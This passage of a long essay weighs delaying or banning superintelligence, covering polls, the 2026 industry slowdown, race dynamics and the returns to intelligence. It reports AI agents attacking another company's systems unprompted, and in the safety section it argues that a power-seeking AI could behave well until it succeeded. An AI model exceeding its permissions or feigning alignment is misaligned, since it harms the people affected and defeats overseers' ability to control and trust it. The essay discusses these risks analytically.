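Under the second condition, the ban would continue until the public wanted superintelligence, even if every expert agreed that it would be harmless. People who mainly value self-government can therefore sign the statement alongside people who mainly fear extinction. Someone who wants a permanent ban can sign too, because the statement requires both conditions to hold before the ban ends but doesn't call for ending it once they do.

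### The long reflection

The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill propose a much longer wait, for a different reason. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord divides humanity's task into three stages. In the first, we reach existential security, which means that existential risk is low and stays low. In the second, the long reflection, people work out what kind of future would be best. We try to bring that future about only in the third.

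Ord thinks we could take a very long time over the second stage, since even thousands of years are short compared with how long humanity could last. Meanwhile, people would carry on with ordinary life. They could cure diseases and settle most practical questions as they arose, but would put off irreversible changes.

Safety alone would therefore not be enough reason to go ahead. Even if engineers learned to build superintelligences that did exactly what they were told, someone would still have to decide whether to fill the galaxy with posthumans, with happy machines of ordinary intelligence or with people much like us. The arguments about Haydn and the oyster, and about Shiller's artificial beings, are far from settled, and a civilisation that acted on the wrong answer might lose most of what it could have had. Ord thinks that preserving humanity in its present form for ever could also waste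 much of its potential, and he doesn't assume that the reflection would favour doing so.

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill describes a difficulty with this proposal, which he calls the lock-in paradox. To stop anyone from fixing the world's values too early, we might have to lock in some rules and institutions, such as free debate and limits on the power of any one group, and those could be wrong too. The economist Robin Hanson objected in 2021 that holding back irreversible change everywhere for so long would require something close to a world government. He is probably right if the reflection lasts thousands of years, because a single group with enough technology could cause such change by leaving for another star and starting to copy itself.

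Human-level minds may also be unable to answer the questions. Philosophers have argued for more than two thousand years about what makes a life go well. If better answers need better minds, and greater intelligence is allowed only once people agree, the reflection could last forever. One compromise is to raise intelligence a little during the reflection, through education or modest enhancement, and leave the large and irreversible steps for later.

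### What Americans tell pollsters

The best-known poll on the subject, the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), surveyed 2,000 US adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. The institute reported that 64 per cent agreed with the position in its statement and 5 per cent supported the status quo. According to Transformer, the 64 per cent consists of 30 per cent who thought superhuman AI should never be developed and 34 per cent who thought it should be developed only after confirmation that it can be controlled and made safe.

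The first group wants a permanent stop and the second wants a delay, so they would disagree once someone showed that a system was safe. The second answer is also easy to agree with because it mentions a benefit of waiting and no drawbacks. It might have had less support if it had also mentioned patients who might die in the meantime, or a foreign rival that might not wait.

In newer polls, more people worry about the speed of AI development than support a ban. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026 and found that a majority preferred measures for safe deployment to either an outright ban or no rules. In September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported an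 Associated Press-NORC poll in which 64 per cent of respondents said AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent said at about the right speed and 8 per cent said too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

Many of these people may not be thinking about superintelligence. A truck driver who spoke to reporters about the AP-NORC poll worried mainly about losing his job. *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, from The Pulse of NH, describes an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll in which 65 per cent saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs and 33 per cent saw a high risk of human extinction. The second figure is smaller but still remarkably high for a product people can buy.

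Together the polls suggest that most Americans would support some delay and that a large minority would support a permanent stop. They don't cover the other 95 per cent of the world's population, who would also be affected by the result.

### The slowdown of 2026

Calls to wait used to come mostly from outside the industry. On 28 July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) lists Amodei among the signers, with the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to deliberately slow AI development. As Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. In September the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws went further. In a letter on the New York State Assembly (2026) website,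 they called on the companies to immediately establish a joint framework for pacing.

Amodei's September essay gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, which could make progress too fast for safety research to follow. The second was that in July, OpenAI's agents had attacked another company's systems without being told to, and he feared what a more capable swarm might do. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies agree on limits with their governments' help, and that those governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He thought "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well.

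OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models that month to work on safety and security. It later wrote that the pause had hurt its competitive position, and that it was making such decisions without knowing whether other companies applied similar standards.

President Donald Trump opposed a general slowdown. On 13 September he acknowledged that some regulation was needed but worried about losing America's lead over China, and said that winning would help deal with the risks (AsiaOne, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). In November he told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposed anything that would "control and stifle" superintelligence (Business Standard, *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*). Some of his allies consider the companies' warnings overblown or self-serving, Garekar (2026) writes in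 *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, and Congress was divided.

On 12 November four nonprofits filed suit in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on a California statute about business practices. The plaintiffs want a court order to stop further development of the most advanced models. Florida had already asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

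On 30 November Amodei published a second essay and announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Smaller research runs continued, which will make up for some of the lost time, according to UA.News's *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants a law to require a longer wait, initially 60 to 90 days, for models that are much more capable than earlier ones, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. An agency could extend the wait, and safety research would be exempt.

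Olle Häggström thinks all of this is far too little. In September he had compared the industry to a driver doing 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's plan to slowing down to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, written after the second essay, Häggström (2026) changed the 50 to 85. He supposes that six more generations of Claude might separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a dangerous level of capability. Six waits of 14 days come to 12 weeks. Under the legal minimum Amodei proposes, six waits of 60 to 90 days would come to between a year and a year and a half. That is roughly the extra time he asked for in September, though companies would lose less if they made progress in other ways during each wait.

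Neither company stopped releasing new models. The Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол* notes that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in the same month as the essay. Anthropic had also just raised $81.3 billion on the stock market, so its shareholders now have an interest in how long any wait lasts.

### People who die during a delay

Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Anyone who proposes a delay has to accept that some people will die shortly before a cure, as he did. In Bostrom's models, waiting is still better for people alive today as long as each year of delay lowers the risk of disaster enough to make up for the deaths during that year.

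Aguirre can also reply that his gates would leave medical tools legal, so the only deaths that count against his proposal are those that a general superintelligence would have prevented and a specialised system would not. Nobody knows how many there would be, but they could be most of the deaths that a superintelligence would prevent, if curing ageing requires a mind that can work across all of biology at once.

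### Delays that never end

As Bostrom warned, a delay can become permanent by accident, and the conditions for ending one can make this more likely. Scientists may be unable to reach a consensus that superintelligence is safe without testing something close to it, which a ban would forbid. Companies and voters would also get used to a world without superintelligence.

How much this matters depends on how good that world would be. Suppose the future is worth 100 with superintelligence if all goes well, and nothing if it kills everyone. Launching now carries a 20 per cent risk, so it is worth 80 on average. Waiting would cut the risk to 5 per cent, but there is a chance q that the wait never ends, in which case the future is worth H. Waiting is then worth

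(1 − q) · 95 + q · H

and is better than launching whenever this exceeds 80. If a future at the human level is worth 50, people should wait as long as the chance of getting stuck is below 33 per cent. If it is worth nothing, the limit is 16 per cent. If it is worth more than 80, they should wait even if they are certain that the delay will be permanent. The calculation leaves out the deaths during the delay, but it shows that the fear of permanence carries weight mainly for people who already think the human level is much worse than what could follow.

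Governments could also write the ban so that it lapses unless they renew it every ten years. Supporters would then have to keep making their case, and the delay would end by default. But the ban might lapse during a political quarrel, before anyone had solved the problem. Whether someone prefers this to a ban that continues by default will depend on whether they fear stagnation or extinction more.

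### Rivals who may not wait

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies as being in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing, whatever the others do, but all would do better if all held back. Countries may be in the same position. In CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026), an expert says that slowing the race could be harder than negotiating the Cold War nuclear treaties.

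Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma depends on what the winner gets. If the first country to build superintelligence could control it, racing might be its best choice whatever its rival did. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the winner dies with everyone else, and a country that understood this would have no reason to race against a rival that was waiting. The main task would then be to convince both governments of the danger and let each check on the other. Trump's belief that winning would help with the risks makes sense only if the winner keeps control.

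Amodei takes a position in between. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He still thinks democracies can slow down enough to make the risks very small. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, doubts this. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then try hard to negotiate. He would resume only if negotiation failed, and then as slowly as possible without losing.

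A US slowdown may also reduce the country's lead over China by less than it seems. Chinese companies use American models, so less capable American models would slow China as well, according to the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. This could preserve part of the lead during a short slowdown, but it could not hold back a determined rival for decades.

A treaty would need inspections. Training the most advanced models takes very large numbers of specialised chips, which few factories can make, and data centres that use as much power as a city, so inspectors could find these more easily than a hidden biological weapons laboratory. But if researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer chips, inspectors would have to watch ever smaller sites. The ban might then become very hard to enforce after thirty years, even if it was easy to enforce for the first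 five.

### What would count as safe

Almost everyone in this debate wants superintelligence to be safe before anyone builds it, but they mean very different things by "safe". Amodei says that the right choices can make the risks "very small". A 1 per cent risk of human extinction is small by the standards of the current discussion, but it amounts to an expected 80 million deaths among people now alive. A one-in-a-million risk amounts to 8,000.

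The proposed tests differ too. OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can monitor what a model is doing. It adds that an AI's makers might be unable to control it if it were far beyond their understanding, even if it were perfectly aligned, with exactly the goals they intended. Amodei would let a qualified agency block models that pass certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety, but he proposes no figures. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz accepts that careful work solves most problems with today's systems, but thinks Amodei merely asserts that it will be enough for much more capable ones.

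A safety test that everyone accepted would have to predict how a system will behave once it is powerful enough to ignore its makers. Good behaviour before then is weak evidence, because a system with the goal of gaining power would also have reason to behave well until it succeeded. Reading a system's goals directly from its internal workings might give better evidence, but researchers can't yet do this reliably.

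Some supporters of delay argue that people who cannot say what safety would look like are not ready to certify it, and they consider this a decisive reason to wait. Critics say the delay would depend on a condition nobody could ever meet. People who propose a delay could at least partly satisfy both sides by naming the evidence that would make them end it. The Statement on Superintelligence leaves that to a future consensus, so until someone specifies the evidence, its signers cannot know whether they have asked for a delay of ten years or a permanent one.

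## How much more greater intelligence could achieve

Most estimates of how much we would lose by delaying or permanently stopping the growth of intelligence are based on the assumption that minds beyond ours would achieve far more than we do. If they would achieve only slightly more, we would lose little even from a permanent stop, and hardly any risk would be worth taking to avoid it. The size of the loss therefore depends on how high the returns to intelligence are above the human level.

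Sceptics mostly accept that AI will be useful. They doubt that raising intelligence would keep bringing benefits, because they expect it to run into limits that no amount of thinking can remove.

### Whether intelligence is one scale

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired magazine, argued in a 2017 essay that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. Nobody can put a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus in order of intelligence, because they are good at different things. A squirrel remembers where it hid several thousand acorns, which no person could do. Kelly expects AI to produce many new kinds of mind that differ from human minds but aren't superior to them. He also thinks every mind has to trade some abilities against others, so a machine built to do everything will do each task worse than a machine specialised for it.

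*What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a chapter written for the collection *Computers with Salaries and Cemeteries* (Flöther, Fay and Hoffmann, 2026), takes a similar view in its pre-review draft. An ability that helps a bat may be useless to a caterpillar, or even a burden, since extra abilities use energy and extra information takes time to sort. On this view, advocates have to specify which abilities a superintelligence would have and which problems they would solve.

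That is a fair demand, but one mind can be more capable than another without there being a single scale. A doctor who diagnoses, operates and explains better than her colleague is the better doctor, however much weight we give each skill. Superintelligence is usually defined by this kind of comparison, field by field. Kelly's point about trade-offs also looks weaker now. GPT-6 Astra, for example, is a general model that handles everyday computer tasks and has solved open problems in mathematics. Specialised machines may be better at particular tasks, but a general mind doesn't have to beat all of them to be much more useful than a person.

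The AI researcher François Chollet made a mathematical version of the objection in his essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017). He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no method does better than chance when we average its results over all possible problems. Chollet concluded that there is no general intelligence, only intelligence specialized for particular problems.

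Yudkowsky replied in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the research institute he co-founded. Most of the problems that the theorem averages over have no pattern at all, whereas the real world is full of patterns. His example is a rule for predicting coin tosses. If a coin has landed heads M times and tails N times, the rule gives the next toss a probability of heads equal to

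(M + 1)/(M + N + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, the rule gives heads a probability of about 67 per cent. Someone who always says 73 per cent will do slightly better if the coin has exactly that bias, but will do badly with most other coins. The rule works for a coin with any bias, after enough tosses. A person can also notice that heads, tails, tails keeps repeating, while the rule only estimates that a third of the tosses are heads. The person's method is therefore more general than the rule, and the rule is more general than always saying 73 per cent, although none of them works on every possible sequence.

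This answers the claim that "more general" has no meaning, but it does not show how much more general than a person a mind could be. The objection also leaves advocates with the problem that growth may be very uneven. A machine might be a thousand times better than us at mathematics and only slightly better at persuading a parliament. If a goal depends on both abilities, the weaker one will limit what the machine achieves.

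### Whether people are already near the limit

Intelligence is probably finite, but a distant limit would still leave room for minds far beyond ours. Kelly expects a limit because physical quantities such as temperature and speed are finite, and he asks why humans could not already be at it. In his reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky gives the example of a supernova, which is not infinitely hot but would still kill someone standing next to it in a heat-resistant suit.

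Miles argues in *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets* (2024) that evolution will never produce minds much more intelligent than ours anywhere in the universe. Clever primates are good at cheating one another, which keeps their groups small. Chimpanzees rarely live in groups of more than a hundred. Once human brains were complex enough for language and shared ideas, culture could hold together groups of thousands or millions. Miles thinks natural selection stopped raising intelligence at that point, because culture had taken over from genes in shaping how people behaved.

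Selection probably didn't stop so completely, since people's genes still affect how many children they have. But even if Miles is right, his ceiling applies only to minds that evolve naturally, and engineers can keep selecting for intelligence as long as they like. His argument may even help advocates. If evolution stopped at our level because it could no longer select for intelligence, that doesn't suggest more intelligence would be useless.

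Chollet later gave a different reason in posts from March 2026, which the economist Noah Smith quotes in his newsletter Noahpinion. Chollet compared raising intelligence to making a ball rounder. Once the ball is nearly a perfect sphere, further improvements make little difference. He accepts that individual people are not quite at the limit and that machines will have faster processing and better memory. But he thinks people can get most of those advantages from their tools.

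The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that many important tasks have a high "irreducible error", which comes from randomness in the events themselves. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting elections, particularly if the people work in teams. If the best possible forecast from the available polls is right 80 per cent of the time and experts are right 77 per cent of the time, greater intelligence could add at most 3 percentage points.

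But the limit depends on what information the forecaster has. An eclipse seems random to someone who knows no astronomy. If doctors correctly diagnose 77 per cent of patients and nobody could exceed 80 per cent with the existing tests, a better mind might invent a test that makes 95 per cent possible. We can't tell how much of our error is irreducible just because experts have stopped improving. The argument is strongest for chaotic systems, where tiny measurement errors soon ruin a forecast, and weakest where the main obstacle is that nobody has thought of the right thing to measure.

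### Culture and the comparison with chimpanzees

In 2017, Chollet argued mainly that intelligence does not come from the brain alone. A child who grows up outside human culture does not develop normal human intelligence. A person born 10,000 years ago with the abilities of a great scientist would never have learned to read. Chollet therefore expected a machine with a superhuman brain and a human body to achieve little more in the modern world than a clever person. If brains mattered so much, he argued, people with exceptionally high IQs would already be solving the world's major problems.

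Yudkowsky answered that humans are too alike for this comparison to reveal much. The mathematician John von Neumann was brilliant, but his brain was not a hundred times larger than anyone else's or ten thousand times faster. No chimpanzee, however bright, has built a rocket, but it would have been wrong to infer that no primate ever could. Yudkowsky wants anyone who argues that superhuman achievement is impossible to check whether the same argument would have ruled out humans surpassing chimpanzees.

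Many of the sceptics' arguments fail this test. But how much the comparison supports superintelligence depends on why humans got so far ahead. In *The intelligence explosion revisited*, Jebari and Lundborg (2018) distinguish an individual's intelligence from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems, for example by using technology. They note that human intelligence has not changed much. People had brains like ours for tens of thousands of years before anyone built a rocket, but they lacked the knowledge that later generations accumulated.

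The decisive step may therefore have been language, which let people build on what others had learned. Humans have taken that step and chimpanzees have not, and a greater mind may have no comparable step left to take. One of Yudkowsky's own examples fits this explanation, because it shows the power of knowledge rather than of greater intelligence. People in 1517 had the same kind of brain as we do, but, as he points out, none of them would have recognised the design of an air conditioner as a way to cool a house, because nobody knew how pressure affects temperature.

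However, only some brains can make use of culture, and a chimpanzee can't learn calculus however it is raised. Yudkowsky also points out that our ancestors' brains grew over the last few million years even though brains use a lot of energy, and he infers that extra brain tissue brought increasing returns. This is some evidence that returns did not fall as intelligence approached the human level, although the returns that matter in evolution are surviving offspring, not scientific discoveries.

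His best example of a machine doing without human culture is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. In three days it surpassed all the knowledge of the game that human players had built up over many generations. But it could play as many games as it needed inside a computer, and the rules determined exactly who had won each one. A machine looking for a cancer drug can't learn this way, because only tests on cells and patients can show whether the drug works.

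### Thinking and experiment

Kelly calls the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress "thinkism". He argues that nobody could work out how cells age just by reading and thinking about every existing paper, because the papers don't contain enough data. Cells also take time to grow, and experiments on them take days or years. He writes that physicists would learn nothing new without a particle collider, even if they became a thousand times smarter.

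Simulations would only partly solve the problem. Kelly argues that a simulation can run faster than the real thing only by leaving something out, and that researchers still have to test its results at the speed of the real world. He is right, but a simplified model can still be very useful if the details it leaves out have little effect on the answer. AlphaFold, for example, can predict the shape of a protein without simulating every atom as the protein folds. It learned to do this from the results of many laboratory experiments, and it now saves researchers from having to run many more.

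Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), tries to work out how much intelligence could achieve despite these obstacles. He borrows the economists' idea of marginal returns. An air force needs both planes and pilots, so once it has run out of planes, extra pilots do little good. Similarly, extra intelligence is worth little when something else is in short supply. Amodei lists five factors that can limit it:

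1. The outside world moves at its own speed, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
2. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where researchers have many theories and too few measurements to choose between them.
3. Some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a very powerful mind could predict them only slightly better than we can.
4. Laws, habits and the need to avoid harming people restrict what anyone can do.
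5. Physical laws set absolute limits, such as the speed of light.

Amodei agrees with Kelly that progress would not be instant. But he thinks intelligence can gradually find ways around most of these limits, for example by inventing a laboratory method to replace slow animal experiments or by designing a better collider.

A simple formula shows how much the slow parts of a project matter. If thinking takes up a share s of the project's time and becomes k times faster, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

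1/((1 − s) + s/k)

This is Amdahl's law again, with thinking in place of the work that processors can share. If thinking became infinitely fast, the factor would be 1/(1 − s).

| Share of time spent thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 1,000 times faster | Thinking infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 times | 1.1 times | 1.1 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 9.9 times | 10 times |
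| 99% | 9.2 times | 91 times | 100 times |

If thinking takes half of a project's time, faster thinking can at most double the project's speed. A ten-year project would still take at least five years. If thinking takes 90 per cent of the time, faster thinking can make the project at most ten times as fast.

People change their methods when one part of a project becomes faster, but the formula assumes that they don't. Yudkowsky guesses that making AI researchers' brains a thousand times faster might speed up AI progress fiftyfold. If so, the formula implies that thinking takes about 98 per cent of their time and that faster computers could speed up progress by only about 2 per cent. Yet he allows for as much as a fivefold gain from computers a thousand times faster, which makes sense only if researchers would use the extra computing power to work differently.

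A better mind could also choose better experiments and so need fewer of them. If it needs only one experiment for every m that people would have run, the speed-up becomes

1/((1 − s)/m + s/k)

If a project spends half its time on thinking and half on experiments, making the thinking instant would double its speed. Halving the number of experiments as well would make it four times as fast, and cutting them to a fifth would make it ten times as fast.

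Even if intelligence stopped at the human level, fast copies of human scientists could make k very large, so greater intelligence would mostly add a larger m in the laboratory. The copies could also raise m, since they could spend the equivalent of centuries planning each experiment. If the stop were permanent, the only loss to science would be having to run the experiments that a greater mind could avoid but a large team of patient human-level minds could not. Nobody has measured how many such experiments there are, and the number probably varies a great deal between fields.

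### How much biology could gain

Amodei thinks the returns to intelligence are high in biology because a few major discoveries, such as a new kind of microscope or a way to edit genes, arguably drive more than half of its progress. They come roughly once a year, and he thinks that a lot more talented, creative researchers could make them at least ten times as fast. If the discoveries drive exactly half of progress and come ten times as fast, while the other half doesn't speed up, biology would advance 5.5 times as fast. Amodei expects more, because he thinks most other progress follows from these discoveries.

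He offers several pieces of evidence that ingenuity is the scarce ingredient. The same few researchers often make more than one of these discoveries, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many of the projects began as small efforts that few people thought promising. Some discoveries came years later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but nobody realised for another 25 years that it could edit genes.

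This is the most specific argument for high returns in a laboratory science, though it draws only on successes. We don't know how many equally ingenious researchers pursued ideas that failed after years of experiments. The evidence also compares human researchers only with each other, so it suggests that a million copies of the best biologists would be enormously valuable, but not that minds far beyond theirs would achieve much more. Amodei's definition of powerful AI requires only that it be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and run in millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. Much of the benefit he describes might therefore remain if the quality of thinking were limited, as long as governments allowed the speed and the copies.

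### Problems that require agreement

*What Good is Superintelligent AI?* concentrates on problems such as climate change and poverty, which persist partly because solving them would require many people to act against their short-term interests. A solution would have to work, arrive in time, be affordable and be morally acceptable to everyone, and such a solution may not exist. The chapter concludes that nobody should make climate change worse now by building more data centres in the hope that a superintelligence will fix it later.

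A plan for reducing emissions is useless if nobody adopts it, and we already have many unused ones. But technology can remove the need for agreement. People need a treaty or a tax to make them switch from coal power to clean electricity that costs twice as much, but most will switch to save money if it costs half as much. According to the chapter, a superintelligence might find a cheap and easy solution, but quite likely would not.

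The argument is less convincing when it claims that a mind of the greatest possible intelligence would take too long to compute its answers, because few advocates of greater intelligence rely on such a mind. A mind that surpassed our best engineers at designing solar cells by as much as they surpass a schoolchild would still be limited in many ways, but it would transform the supply of energy. Greater intelligence would do much less to settle disputes over who should pay for flood defences or whose land should be flooded, because these are conflicts of interest, which better understanding may not resolve.

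### What the mathematics of 2026 shows

Greater intelligence should achieve the most in mathematics, where nearly all the work is thinking rather than experiment. The results from 2026 fit this expectation. In July 2025 the best AI system solved about 5 per cent of the problems in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test from Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. By September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected set of 43 problems, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). But the people who wrote the problems already knew the answers, so even a perfect score would not show that a machine can go beyond human mathematics.

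Unsolved problems are a better test of that. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested AI systems on 68 problems from the collection associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all still open in August 2026. Bloom chose them from 652 open problems for their interest and difficulty. To solve one, a system had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, in a single attempt with a budget of $300. Astra solved two of the 68, or 3 per cent.

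That score is much lower than 97.6 per cent, but no mathematician had solved any of the 68 problems when the test began. Epoch AI has since listed solutions to 17 of them, including those that people found without AI. It notes in its announcement that having to write a proof in Lean is an additional burden, so the score may understate what the systems can discover.

OpenAI's announcements look more impressive. Around the start of August, it published solutions to ten open problems, found by an early version of Astra. It estimated that the computation needed to find them would cost about $2,000 in total, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. That is about $200 per solution, whereas Astra's budget for the 68 Erdős problems was $20,400, or about $10,000 for each of the two it solved. The problems differ, but selection may explain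 much of the gap. Epoch AI says companies have disclosed little about the experiments behind such results, and we can't calculate a success rate without knowing how many attempts failed.

In October OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts from a model it had not made public (The Next Web, *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, 2026). Many include proofs in Lean, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. Even with a Lean proof, a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question and judge whether the answer matters, as SiliconANGLE (2026) noted of the ten earlier results. None of those ten had been peer reviewed at that point.

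OpenAI has overstated its results before. In October 2025 one of its executives claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems. The model had only found existing papers that Bloom, who runs the database of Erdős problems, did not know about. Bloom called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation". He was much more impressed by Astra's ten results, which he called "big news".

A mathematician who took a month to check and understand each of the 722 manuscripts would need 60 years to finish. The slow part of mathematics may therefore be shifting from finding proofs to understanding them. Smith reports in Noahpinion that Terence Tao, one of the greatest living mathematicians, used AI to help him understand a machine's disproof of the Jacobian Conjecture, which had been open for 87 years.

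The results also vary in importance, as Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* stresses, so the number of manuscripts is a poor measure of progress. Still, the results from 2026 strongly suggest that greater ability continues to bring gains in mathematics. It is much less clear that those gains came from thoughts better than any human could have. The systems may have succeeded largely by trying more approaches than a person has time for. If so, human-level minds that ran faster could have found many of the same proofs.

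### Laboratory science and the economy

Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) suggests that progress in mathematics could speed up discoveries in medicine and engineering. The evidence for this is much weaker. In September Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* (2026). But a group in Copenhagen said it had already studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude, as The New York Times reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

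If the Copenhagen group is right, the case fits Kelly's view quite well, because Claude was working with the results of years of human research. Claude could still have noticed something the group had missed, and a mind that finds more in existing data is valuable. We cannot infer from one disputed discovery how much faster laboratory science could go. That would require comparing similar research projects with and without AI, from the first idea to a confirmed result.

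Software provides better evidence about the economy. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but releases of finished software by only 30 per cent, with no matching rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). As a rough illustration, if coding became 2.8 times as fast and the same developers released software 1.3 times as often, the bottleneck formula implies that coding originally took up about 36 per cent of release time. Even instant coding would then raise releases by only 56 per cent.

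However, much of the remaining work is also thinking. Developers have to decide what to build, test it and work out why it fails, and more capable AI could help with all of this. The finding therefore shows low returns to writing code faster, but not necessarily to greater intelligence. The downloads are a more worrying sign for advocates, because users have limited time and attention. If people don't use the additional software, producing more of it will bring them little benefit.

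*(Artificial) Intelligence saturation and the future of work* applies a similar idea to the whole economy. Its model divides production into intelligence and physical work, and each makes the other more useful. In a simple version, with both starting at 1, output is

2/(1/I + 1/P)

where I is the amount of intelligence and P the amount of physical work. Multiplying intelligence by ten raises output from 1 to about 1.8, and even unlimited intelligence could only double it. To go further, the economy needs more physical work. If robots double P as well, the maximum doubles to 4, so the limit depends on how quickly machines can build more machines. Greater intelligence could help to design better robots, but somebody still has to mine the metal and build the factories.

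Smith accepts that individual human intelligence may already be close to the point of diminishing returns, but he still expects very large gains from AI. Some of these gains don't require minds above the human level. Machine minds are easy to copy, and AI could collect practical knowledge now spread among thousands of workers. His example is the German company Zeiss, whose employees make extraordinarily precise mirrors using so many small tricks that nobody there could write them all down.

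His third reason might require them. Smith suspects that some parts of the world follow patterns too complicated for anyone to grasp or explain, which he calls "cloud laws". Language may be one example, since researchers failed for decades to reduce it to simple rules, but AI models then learned to use it fluently. If turbulence or the economy follows such laws, a machine might learn to control it by holding vast amounts of data in its working memory. Smith thinks even very large groups of people could not do this, because they have to simplify what they know before they can explain it to each other. If he is right, a cap on machine intelligence would prevent these discoveries only if it also limited machines' working memory to a human's.

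## Whether more intelligent beings would matter more morally

A superintelligence could cure every disease and still matter no more in its own right than a calculator. But if greater intelligence makes a being's interests count for more, building superintelligences would create claims on the world's resources that might outweigh ours.

### Minds that feel nothing

*Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (Elamrani, 2025) distinguishes functional consciousness, the information processing behind a conscious mind, from phenomenal consciousness, what it feels like to see red or be in pain. A philosophical zombie, an imaginary being that works exactly like a human but has no inner experience, would have only functional consciousness.

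Many people think that a being without phenomenal consciousness has no welfare. A philosophical zombie behaves like a human but has no experiences. If someone broke its leg, it would scream and limp as a person would, but it would feel nothing. On this view, the injury would not be bad for the zombie, and making the zombie more intelligent would not give it welfare.

Having goals doesn't seem to be enough either. *Might wireheaders turn into paperclippers?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of an electrical switch with one position labelled "pleasure" and the other "pain". Hardly anyone would care which way it was set. A machine that fills the universe with paper clips fully satisfies its reward function, but the post argues that this might be no more valuable than setting the switch to "pleasure". It also proposes valuing other beings' experiences only so far as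 they resemble human ones. A commenter objected that aliens who had nothing like human pain could use the same rule to conclude that torturing people isn't bad. The objection is a good reason not to require that valuable experiences resemble ours, but it isn't a reason to think that a being could have welfare without any experience.

Other philosophers base moral status on agency. An agent has aims, makes plans and acts for reasons, and wrecking those plans overrides the agent's will even if it feels no frustration. Researchers quoted in Ynetnews' *Has AI become conscious?* treat agency as a possible basis for moral significance, warning that some AI systems may soon be "conscious and/or robustly agentic".

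We seem to have interests in things we will never experience. If a woman asks her son to take care of her garden after she dies, he arguably wrongs her by paving it over. But she was conscious when she came to love the garden, so the case doesn't show that agency without consciousness would have been enough to give her that interest.

The agency view can also make welfare absurdly easy to produce. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that a machine could have a preference that at least fourteen stars exist. If satisfying any agent's preferences is good, then building a trillion of these machines would be one of the best things anyone could do. Someone who bases moral status on agency can avoid this conclusion by requiring more of an agent, such as the ability to reflect on its aims and endorse them. Intelligence then matters directly, because a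 very simple mind could not reflect in this way.

### The debate over AI consciousness in 2026

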